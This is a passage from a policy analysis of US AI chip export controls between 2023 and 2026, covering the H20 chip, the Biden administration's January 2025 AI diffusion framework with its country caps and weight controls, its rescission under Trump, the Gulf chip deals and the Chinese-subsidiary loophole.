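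The H20 is harder to explain this way. Its specifications were public in November 2023, 14 months before Biden left office. But officials may not have known how important inference would become. Kendler, the former BIS licensing chief, told The Wire China that officials did their best with the information they had, but that the information kept changing. IFP thinks AI engineers could see by about spring 2024 that chips like the H20 would be crucial, and o1 made this clear to everyone that September.

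Biden's officials then had four months left and the legal means to restrict the H20. They could have done so by letter to Nvidia or under the 2022 supercomputer control, which by IFP's calculation would cover a cluster of about 2,700 H20s. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales on supercomputer grounds in April 2025 but later reversed itself. Biden's officials were also writing other long, complicated rules that winter, so they had either run short of time or decided that the H20 mattered less.

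There is also a case that US officials left the H20 on sale deliberately. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht argues that American policy aimed to keep China from building its own frontier models, not to hold back its growth in general, and that the H20 was a chip for using AI rather than developing it. The October 2023 rule partly supports him, because BIS said its new limits covered chips for AI training. But in the same rule, BIS also warned about China's "development and deployment" of advanced models, and the H20 was very good for deployment.

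Someone with a race motive could have accepted Leicht's distinction in 2023, when training new models seemed to decide who led. By late 2024 the distinction was much harder to defend. Nvidia could also sell every chip it made, so the H20 sales that helped China also held back its American rivals by taking up factory capacity that could have produced better chips for them.

Biden's officials now say they would eventually have banned the H20. IFP mentions reports in 2025 that a rule covering the chip might be ready, which gives the claim some support, though it is unclear who drafted the rule. The officials also risk nothing by making the claim, and they made it while criticising Trump for letting the chip be sold. Even if the claim is true, an official who thought AGI was a few years away would have had good reason to prioritise the H20 over most other work in those last four months.

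## The January 2025 diffusion framework: limits on chip sales worldwide

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exports of the best AI chips to any country would need a licence. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also capped the computing power that most countries could buy and, for the first time, restricted exports of AI models as well as chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration then told BIS's enforcement staff not to apply the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so companies never had to follow it. The framework is still useful evidence of motives because it sets out in detail where Biden's officials wanted the world's AI computing power to be.

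### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Canada; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland | No cap, and usually no licence once the buyer had signed a certificate |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap on each country, with several ways to exceed it |
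| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others | Licences normally refused, as before |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries, though subtracting the other two groups from the UN's 193 members leaves about 150.

BIS applied two tests in choosing the 18 allies. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and local companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. BIS did not explain how particular countries had failed. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members passed, and several NATO allies, such as Poland, Portugal and Greece, did not. The licence requirement depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, so a Polish company with a data centre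 in Berlin would still have needed a licence.

For each country in the middle group, BIS would normally approve licences up to a total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that. In H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 50,000

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same figure. A government could have doubled its country's cap by promising the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS measured the cap in computing power, so newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have bought only about 22,000 of them under the original cap.

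### How a country could exceed its cap

Small orders did not count towards the cap. Each company in the middle group could buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. At full speed, that many chips would need almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation at which BIS began to control a model. But smugglers could have exceeded a country's three-year cap in one year by using thirty front companies that each bought the maximum. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* reports that former officials suggested lowering the limit to about 500 chips.

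Large buyers could apply to become approved data-centre operators. A company from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country and an agreement between that country's government and the US government. It could then own the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s there in early 2025, 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to stay about 12 months, or "one generation", behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The limit for early 2026 was about 120,000 H100s, so BIS thought a leading cluster had reached roughly that size by early 2025.

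Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a single approval covering every country outside the embargoed group. Approved companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

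Poland shows how these limits would have worked together. Suppose that its government gives the promises needed to double the cap, that ten Polish companies use the small-order exception to the full for three years, and that one Polish company becomes an approved operator. Suppose also that an American cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s puts 7% of them in Poland. By the end of 2027 the country could have:

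| Route | H100s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, with the doubled cap | 100,000 |
| Small orders by ten companies | 51,000 |
| One approved Polish operator | 320,000 |
| One approved American operator | 140,000 |
| **Total** | **611,000** |

The basic cap of 50,000 was therefore a small part of what Poland could have obtained. Three-quarters of the chips in this example belong to approved operators, which had to accept American security rules and inspections. They also needed permission from BIS to train a model in Poland with 10²⁶ operations or more. They could run such models for Polish users and adapt them with further training that used up to 25% as many operations as the original training.

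### Protecting chips and model weights

The framework would have required approved operators to meet the strictest standard the US government sets for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and to pass an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site would have needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for China's government, military or intelligence services. They would also have had to remove Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from their supply chains and tell BIS twice a year where their chips were.

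A middle-group operator also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested, for example, timing signals between a chip and a nearby secure server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves the chip is close.

The control on models covered their weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who copies the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export a model's weights if its developer did not publish them and training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. It would normally refuse these licences for companies from outside the allied group. American and allied companies could store weights in most other countries if they met the security conditions. The control also covered models that foreign companies had trained on chips made with American technology.

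The security conditions limited how fast a model's weights could leak. If an interface released data quickly enough for someone to extract a whole model within six months, the operator had to replace that interface with a narrow one designed for a specific purpose, such as answering users' questions. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, the limit would be about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

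BIS did not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. It knew of none that had been trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal it. The control would therefore have weakened as open models, including Chinese ones, improved. People abroad could still use American models over the internet.

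### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, increased the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was in a closely allied country. It cited intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But it also thought the world could not enjoy AI's full benefits unless foreign companies could buy large numbers of chips, so it set the caps as a compromise. Officials gave the press a simpler explanation, saying they wanted to stop China from getting American technology through third countries and using it to strengthen its military, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025).

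BIS was cautious about future capabilities, writing that improvements "may continue as AI developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models". It was more definite about the next generation, models trained with 10²⁶ operations, which it said would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten American security. It noted that leading developers were multiplying their computing power each year and planned far larger clusters by the end of the decade. It did not mention AGI or any point at which one country would win.

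BIS said it was now concerned about larger quantities of chips. Its earlier controls had rested on the finding that even small quantities would help certain armies and intelligence services. The new controls restricted quantities large enough to train the most advanced models. Weapons designers do not need that many chips, so the new limits are stronger evidence of a race motive than anything in the earlier rules.

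### o3, DeepSeek V3 and the 120-day delay

Two events in December 2024 made the framework seem more urgent. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning rather than knowledge. GPT-4o, released that May, had scored about 5%. François Chollet, who created the test and had doubted that AGI was near, said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. A few days later, DeepSeek released V3, which outperformed every American open model.

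TIME reported in January that these results had led many people in Washington and Silicon Valley to expect AGI sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would probably arrive during Trump's term. According to TIME, some US officials, whom it did not name, saw the events as confirming what they had argued for years, that restricting China's access to AI was essential for national security. They reasoned that the first superpower to reach AGI would probably gain a decisive advantage.

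The releases of o3 and V3 came too late to have shaped the framework. BIS had studied the question with other departments for a year, and had based the operators' limits on a long analysis of how fast clusters were growing. A speaker on Lawfare's podcast called the framework "another consecutive move" after the earlier chip controls, and thought many people had expected it. The Wire China says officials "rushed out" the framework as fears grew that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both accounts may be right if officials hurried to finish after a year of study. At most, the two releases could have made officials keener to publish the framework themselves instead of leaving it to Trump.

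V3 was also a poor argument for this rule. DeepSeek says it trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, though TIME took the model's strength as a sign that smuggled chips were training leading Chinese models. Training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the framework's threshold, so the ban on training the largest models in Malaysia would not have applied if DeepSeek had rented chips from an approved operator there.

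BIS gave companies 120 days from publication to comply, so that they could study the rule and comment on it. It had rejected this kind of delay in October 2022, when it feared Chinese buyers would stockpile. This time it tried to limit stockpiling by counting exports from 13 January against the caps. In a three-year race to AGI, 120 days is about a ninth of the time available. But Biden's officials had only a week left to enforce anything, so a shorter deadline would have achieved little unless Trump's officials agreed with the policy. The delay is therefore weak evidence about how urgent Biden's officials thought the policy was.

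### What Biden's officials wanted

The framework's terms give only limited support to critics who saw it as an attempt to constrain Trump. Nvidia complained that the Biden administration had issued it "in its last days in office", and the rule would take effect unless the new administration acted. But companies did not have to comply at once. An administration that wanted to bind its successor would have required this, so that companies had already reorganised their business by the time Trump's officials reviewed the policy. BIS did require quick compliance with its foundry rule, which it issued the same week with a deadline of 31 January. Trump could also withdraw the framework as easily as Biden had issued it, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first.

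Biden's officials more likely expected Trump's to agree with them. Gregory Allen of CSIS told TIME that the new administration would quite likely find the policy appealing, because competition with China over AI had reached a critical moment. TIME also noted that many of Trump's incoming aides were hawkish on China. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) told clients that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under Trump.

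BIS's wish to stop smuggling explains much of the framework. BIS wrote that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where sales needed no licence, and a worldwide requirement would at least have shown BIS who was buying what. The reports and location checks served the same purpose. But smuggling does not explain why BIS also limited approved operators. A Polish company that had passed every check, excluded Chinese equipment and opened its records to American inspectors still had to stay a year behind the leading clusters. Smuggling also does not explain why American companies had to keep half of their computing power at home, since their data centres in Germany or Japan posed little risk of diversion.

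BIS gave a more cautious reason for the lag. The delay would give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread around the world. The security conditions fit this reason well. But the framework mainly addressed the risk of models falling into the wrong hands, and much less the risk of what Americans might build. Developers in the United States could still train and release any model they liked, and the framework did not restrict open models.

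The limits on approved operators make most sense if officials wanted the United States and its close allies to keep the lead in training frontier models. Ben Buchanan, a former CSET researcher who became Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that he did not know whether AI that could do almost any mental task would arrive within about four years, but that he expected something like it. That forecast is close to what a race motive requires. Buchanan spoke six weeks after he left office, so he had less time to revise his memories than officials who spoke later.

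Other evidence points to a longer contest. Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender", which implies that the country must defend its lead indefinitely. Officials also spent time deciding how many chips Poland and India could have while H20s were still going to China, which fits a long contest better than a short race.

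The framework does not fit a bargaining motive. Washington offered countries more chips in return for promises to protect the chips, and it offered Beijing nothing.

### Objections from Nvidia and excluded allies

Nvidia had the most to lose, since the framework would have limited its sales in most of the world. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He argued that it would hand market share to China and "squander America's hard-won technological advantage". *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, published by Brookings, made the same objection from outside the industry.

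The European Union objected that the rule split its single market. On the day of the announcement, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Under the rule, Poland and other excluded members could get more chips through government promises and approved operators, but they would have had to negotiate for what Germany received automatically, and BIS had not told them why.

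Allen accepted that the rule might push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, but told TIME that those suppliers could not serve them in time, so the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips." He estimated that a chipmaker needs five to ten years to start making advanced chips, even with huge investment, and said that China could not buy the best equipment.

His argument is strongest if AGI is near, as he assumed. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly argued that AGI might come soon and that the United States had "no time to spare" in forming a global strategy. If AGI came later, Chinese chipmakers would have time to win over the customers Washington turned away.

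Even without AGI, Allen's estimate is a partial answer to Nvidia's argument. BIS had set the caps only up to 2027 and planned to review them every year, so it could have raised them before Chinese chips became a serious alternative. But other governments might not have waited to see whether it would. A country planning ten years of data centres has to consider whether its supplier might cut it off, and the framework gave most of the world a reason to worry about this. The caps also would not have stopped these countries from adopting Chinese AI, since they could download DeepSeek's models for free and run them on the American chips they were still allowed to buy.

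## Dropping the diffusion framework, May 2025

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS also promised a regulation to repeal the framework and another to replace it.

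BIS said it dropped the framework because it would have burdened American companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason was close to the European Union's complaint in January. BIS had already called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The announcement ends with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance", but it does not mention AGI or a deadline for the United States to be ahead.

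### The guidance on Huawei and diversion

The same day, BIS issued three pieces of guidance that tightened the controls. The most aggressive one concerned Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D AI chips. American rules forbid anyone to buy, use, finance or service a product if they know that someone broke US export law in making or shipping it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argued that this probably covers every advanced Chinese AI chip. Chinese designers and factories probably rely on American software or machines, so the designer needed a US licence to send its design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the chips. A company in Malaysia or Brazil that used Ascend chips produced without those licences risked fines, prison or losing access to American goods. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it or take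 it apart.

Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that BIS at first said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls. BIS published an updated press release on 16 May, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes, and the version now on its website warns only of "risks". The softer wording makes little difference to most companies. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* told clients that the guidance amounted to a ban.

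The other two documents dealt with American chips. According to Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, one warned that a seller might need a licence to supply a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese firms. The other listed signs that a buyer might be planning to pass chips on to China, such as a data centre without enough power or cooling to run them.

Washington and Beijing had announced a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva the day before, and Beijing protested that the Huawei guidance undermined it. Officials who saw chip controls mainly as something to bargain with in talks with China would have had good reason to delay the guidance a few weeks. The softer wording three days later may have been a concession, or lawyers may have thought the first version claimed too much.

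### Chips for the Gulf

Trump was in Riyadh when BIS made its announcement. That day, Nvidia agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The first shipment would be 18,000 GB300 chips. AMD and Humain announced plans to spend up to $10 billion on data centres using 500 megawatts.

The agreement with the United Arab Emirates was larger. On 15 May the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts, about half the power that all the world's AI chips needed, according to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. The Emirati company G42 would build it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get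 the rest.

If all the chips were B200s, each would count as about 2.3 H100s under the export rules. Over three years, the reported plan would compare with the framework as follows:

| Owner of the chips in the UAE | Reported plan, in H100s | Framework's limit at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 680,000 | 320,000, if BIS had approved it as an operator |
| American companies | 2.7 million | 7% of each company's worldwide total |

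American companies would have needed about 39 million H100s' worth of chips in total to keep 2.7 million in the UAE without exceeding the framework's 7% limit. Epoch AI estimated the world total at 15 million. The plan was therefore impossible under the framework, even though Americans would have owned most of the chips.

The chips arrived much more slowly than these plans called for. Exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licences under the October 2023 rule, which the administration had kept. Commerce did not approve sales to G42 and Humain until November 2025, and then only up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each.

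The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, administration advisers said that other countries have to choose between American and Chinese AI, so Trump could use the American lead to bring them onto American systems and get investment in return. In such deals, the administration would be bargaining with partners rather than with Beijing. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* also suggested that the replacement rule might become part of the tariff negotiations then under way.

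### Eighteen months in which the rule was still law

The press release could not repeal the framework, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026. Until then, a company that shipped 10,000 H100s to Poland without a licence was breaking the law as written and relying on BIS not to punish it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much of this risk to take.

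BIS was unclear about what it had done. Its website said it had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF of the same release said it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to decide the legal status of the release. A year after the announcement, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the framework was still legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO in January that it had only begun repealing it. Commerce had also argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion, but GAO found that the decision not to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

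BIS never issued the replacement. It sent a draft to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The draft was meant to repeal parts of the framework and set up a "more streamlined" system for exporting AI. BIS withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

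The most serious confusion concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was based. For the strongest chips, Biden's officials moved this requirement into the same paragraph of the regulations as the framework's worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, some exporters wondered whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

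On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips through subsidiaries without restriction. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said the older license requirement had applied all along, because it predated the framework and the promise not to enforce covered only what the framework had added.

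Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* states that Commerce had created the gap, but that it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. The only estimate is one unnamed source's guess of hundreds of thousands, which Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats from the South China Morning Post.

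The gap was probably an accident. On the day it dropped the framework, BIS also warned cloud companies about training models for Chinese firms, which would make little sense if it meant to let those firms buy the chips themselves. But the announcement made no exception for Chinese subsidiaries, and BIS took a year to clear up the question. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) traces the doubt to that announcement. Even in 2026, BIS let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". A government that thought AGI was two or three years away should have noticed such a gap sooner and wanted to know where the chips were.

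BIS finally removed most of the framework in November 2026, including the country caps and the control on model weights, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exemption for some manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### What Trump's officials thought about the race

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's "AI czar", had called for the decision on X five days earlier. According to The Wire China, he wrote in capitals, "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go." He still wanted to stop chips from reaching China illegally, but thought doing so should not prevent sales to partners that accepted reasonable security conditions.

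Sacks meant something different by the race than Amodei or Buchanan did. A few weeks later, on his podcast, he said he "would define winning as the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". The tech stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips to models and applications. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who worked with Sacks, has similarly proposed measuring success by market share, meaning the share of the world's tokens that American chips and models produce. On this view, a data centre in Riyadh full of Nvidia chips is a gain for the United States because it might otherwise have been full of Huawei's, whereas the framework would have counted it against a limit.

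Both men also rejected the idea that AGI was about to decide the contest. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind, had proved wrong. He pointed out that several companies' best models were about equally good. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

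These are the clearest statements by any officials in this story that they did not believe in a closing window, but they came three months after the decision. They also followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected more. In the spring, Sacks had sounded quite different. He argued on his podcast that algorithms, chips and data centres would each improve about a hundredfold in four years:

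100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

Sacks expected AI's total capacity to grow a millionfold by 2029, so he did not think progress was slow. He could still oppose the framework if he expected AI to become extremely powerful without any one company or country gaining a permanent lead. But Chris McGuire, who helped write Biden's controls, believes something similar, so the forecast alone does not explain Sacks's opposition. Sacks also had to believe that selling chips abroad would strengthen the American position more than the resulting smuggling would help China.

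According to The Wire China, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at a CSIS event in July 2025 that the most powerful chips should stay under export controls and out of China. He added that the United States was "not necessarily cutting everything off". He described the policy in terms of chips rather than timelines, so his remarks don't show when, or whether, he expected AGI.

### The AI Action Plan

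The administration set out its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose introduction Sacks and Kratsios signed with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They described a race for "global dominance" and wanted American chips, models and applications to become the world's "gold standard". They thought the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a kind of race motive, but it concerns how widely American AI is used rather than who builds AGI first.

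The plan's proposals on exports were nonetheless close to Biden's. It recommended keeping advanced chips from adversaries, checking where exported chips were, and monitoring their use more closely in countries where diversion was likely. The framework had also included location checks. The plan called for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and more pressure on allies to match American rules. It did not propose lifting any existing control on China.

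The tighter limits on machines fit an attempt to keep a lead through a long contest better than indifference to the lead. It is unclear how far the plan guided decisions, since the administration had already agreed that month to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China.

After leaving the government in August 2025, Dean Ball, one of the plan's lead writers, told The Wire China that the usual military explanation for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that the Chinese military will get the AI it needs anyway, and that the controls are really about ordinary business and consumer use. His view is hard to reconcile with the plan, which justified the controls partly by the new military capabilities that computing power makes possible. But it shows that at least one person who drafted the policy saw it as economic competition.

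### Who was left to object

Under Biden, the National Security Council's technology directorate had designed the chip controls and overruled the Commerce Department when it wanted weaker ones. In April 2025, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer, Trump fired the directorate's senior director, David Feith, whom he had appointed a few months earlier. The administration later closed the directorate and replaced it with a team that worked on supply chains. In July, the State Department closed the office that helped coordinate its policy on chips and AI.

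A former State Department official told The Wire China that decisions on AI increasingly came from a few people, particularly Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kessler had limited access to Lutnick, his superior. Another former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The State Department replied that its reorganisation had sped up decisions without losing important abilities.

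Loomer's campaign was about loyalty to Trump, so Feith's dismissal is weak evidence of what anyone thought about AGI. But a president who believed the next three years of AI would settle the contest with China would probably have kept the staff who understood chips, or replaced them quickly. The closure also makes later delays harder to interpret, because the officials most likely to have noticed the problem with Chinese subsidiaries had left. A year of inaction may therefore reflect a lack of staff rather than a choice.

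### Which explanation fits

Gulf diplomacy explains the timing of the decision better than its scope. Trump could hardly have announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi on the day companies had to start obeying limits that made it impossible. But he could have raised the limits for Saudi Arabia and the UAE and kept them for everyone else. Dropping the whole framework also freed Poland, India and most of the world from the caps, and the administration asked them for nothing in return. That gave away leverage, which is odd for a government that wanted to use chips in tariff negotiations. It kept its leverage in the Gulf only because the October 2023 licence requirements still applied there.

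Commercial interest fits more of the facts. Nvidia had campaigned against the framework and got what it wanted, and the Huawei guidance threatened customers of Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Yet the administration had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China a month earlier. If the administration had only wanted to help Nvidia, it would have started with China, where a change of policy was worth billions of dollars to the company. So until July 2025, commercial interest explains US policy towards the rest of the world but not towards China.

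Sacks's idea of winning through market share accounts for both, because it means selling to everyone except the main rival. But most of the evidence for it would look the same if officials just wanted American companies to sell more. Either motive would lead to the end of the caps, the attack on Huawei and the Gulf agreements. The two would lead to different decisions only where a sale would help an American company but also strengthen China's AI, as with the H20. Even that case may not distinguish them, because someone who wants the whole world on American technology could decide to include China.

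The argument about market share also depends on how long the contest will last. Michael Horowitz, a Biden Defense Department official who worked on the framework, told The Wire China that exporting more chips makes it more likely that some will reach China, while restricting exports more tightly leaves more room for Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers had very little to sell in 2025. Lutnick told Congress in June that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, less than half of what the UAE alone hoped to import from Nvidia. If that was right, Huawei would have needed at least several years to take over the markets that the framework restricted, and its competition would hardly have mattered in a race that ended in 2028.

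Fear of losing customers to Huawei therefore made most sense for officials who expected the competition to continue into the 2030s. That fear is better evidence against belief in a closing window than the posts of August 2025, because it was part of the reasoning behind the decision. It is not conclusive, since Sacks seems to have disagreed with Lutnick about how many chips China could make. In August he criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. If he expected large Chinese exports within a year or two, he could have worried about Huawei even in a short race.

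The Gulf agreements do not settle the question of timing. American companies were to own four-fifths of the UAE's chips, and data centres in the United States were struggling to get enough electricity. An official in a hurry to reach AGI might have been glad to let OpenAI use Emirati power, provided nobody could steal its models there. The framework had contained detailed security rules to prevent such theft. The administration dropped them along with the caps and left security to be negotiated country by country. That was a much greater risk if the models were about to become decisive.

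Officials later became more worried about the models. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the government screen users of its own new model. Commerce lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within weeks, according to *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, says Anthropic* (Geo News, 2026). Those restrictions went further than the framework, which had controlled the export of a model's weights but let people abroad use the model over the internet. The episode suggests that the officials who dropped the framework did not oppose restricting AI itself in principle. In May 2025, they may not have thought any model was powerful enough to need it.

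## Nvidia's H20: banned in April 2025, back on sale by August

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, a restriction Biden's officials had never imposed. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese companies then bought almost none of the chips.

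On 20 January, the day Trump took office and about three months before the ban, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, later said the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek (Malay Mail, 2025). DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800s, so the H20 was probably more important for running such models than for training them.

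### A stricter ban than Biden's

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China, according to a Nvidia filing quoted by TipRanks (2025). The requirement also applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad, and to any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its speed of data exchange with other chips, or a combination of the two.

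Biden's limits on finished chips did not cover memory speed, and the H20's fast memory made it good at inference. The new requirement covered memory speed, and Nvidia could not get around it by renaming or slightly changing the chip. It also took effect at once, whereas Biden's officials took ten months to ban the A800 after recognising the problem.

Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion on H20s that it had already made or ordered parts for. The charge turned out to be $4.5 billion, as Nvidia (2025) reported in its results for the quarter. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion:

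4.6 + 2.5 = $7.1 billion

Nvidia's total revenue from China had averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter in the previous financial year. Chinese demand was therefore growing fast when the government cut off sales. The growth came either from reasoning models needing more inference or from buyers expecting a ban.

A government racing to AGI might well have banned the H20. But a government that wanted something to bargain with also had reason to start with a painful ban, and this ban came a week after Trump announced his new tariffs. The supercomputer explanation does little to identify the motive either. The 2022 rule already restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers, so citing that use was the quickest legal way to stop the sales, whatever officials' main concern was. Critics had been urging officials to use the rule. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales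 to China*, a reprinted Reuters story, quotes a group that thought Tencent and DeepSeek had very likely broken it already.

### Chip-design software for magnets

China responded to the tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in phones, electric cars and weapons, often as powerful magnets. It dominates the world's supply. American officials expected exports to resume after the Geneva truce of 12 May, but shipments came slowly. "When they didn't deliver the rare-earth magnets, we put on our countermeasures," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June, according to CNN.

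One countermeasure was a restriction on chip-design software, which engineers use to arrange the billions of transistors on a chip and to test the design before manufacture. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that BIS wrote to Cadence on 23 May and to Synopsys on 29 May, and placed similar restrictions on Siemens. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence now needed a licence for any sale involving a party in China, or a Chinese military user anywhere else.

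In late June, Lutnick told Bloomberg that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July (Synopsys, 2025). It also lifted restrictions on ethane, a gas used to make plastics, according to *US Lifts Block on Chip Software, Ethane for China Rare Earths*.

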